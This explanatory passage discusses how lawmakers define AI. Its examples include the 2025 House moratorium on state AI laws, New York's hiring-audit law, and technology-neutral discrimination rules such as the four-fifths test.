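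Some drafters want a broad definition. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Like New York's hiring law, the bill defined automated decision systems to include processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It covered any such process that produced a score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced or replaced a human decision.

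In New York, a long list of techniques brings more software under regulation, but in the moratorium the same list would have shielded more software from state law, including simple statistical scores that few people would call AI. The moratorium would probably have made New York's hiring law unenforceable. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Someone who supported the moratorium so that chatbots could develop freely might not have realised that it also covered the scoring of tenants and job applicants, so in this case the public had more reason to be confused than the drafters.

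### Laws that avoid defining AI

The moratorium made an exception for general laws that treated AI and comparable software alike, which is one practical argument for writing such laws. A *technology-neutral* law regulates a harm or an activity whatever tool people use. Discrimination law is an example. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, regulators may look more closely if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If an employer accepts 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is

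21 ÷ 30 = 0.7,

which is below 0.8. The calculation is the same whether a manager, a points table or a learned model chose the applicants, and nobody can escape it by arguing about what counts as AI.

Aspen Digital's handbook also argues that a law written around today's chatbots could become outdated, as early American telecommunications law did. That law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits, so regulators later had trouble classifying data networks like the internet. The handbook suggests that drafters ask at the start whether their aims depend on a system being AI, and treat trouble defining "AI" as a sign that those aims may not.

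A law against discrimination helps only if someone discovers the discrimination. Regulators normally have to investigate a complaint to see an employer's selection rates, and rejected applicants rarely know enough to file one. New York's law is meant to solve this by requiring employers to publish the figures every year. A law like this must define which tools it covers so that employers know which ones to audit. The publication requirement also can't replace a ban on discrimination, since New York's law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be.

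Some rules have to name a technology, including those on testing the most capable models and those requiring that people know when they are talking to a machine. Even these rules don't need a general definition of AI. Drafters can name the narrower thing they mean, such as a conversational service or a model that passes certain tests of ability, and change that description when the technology changes.
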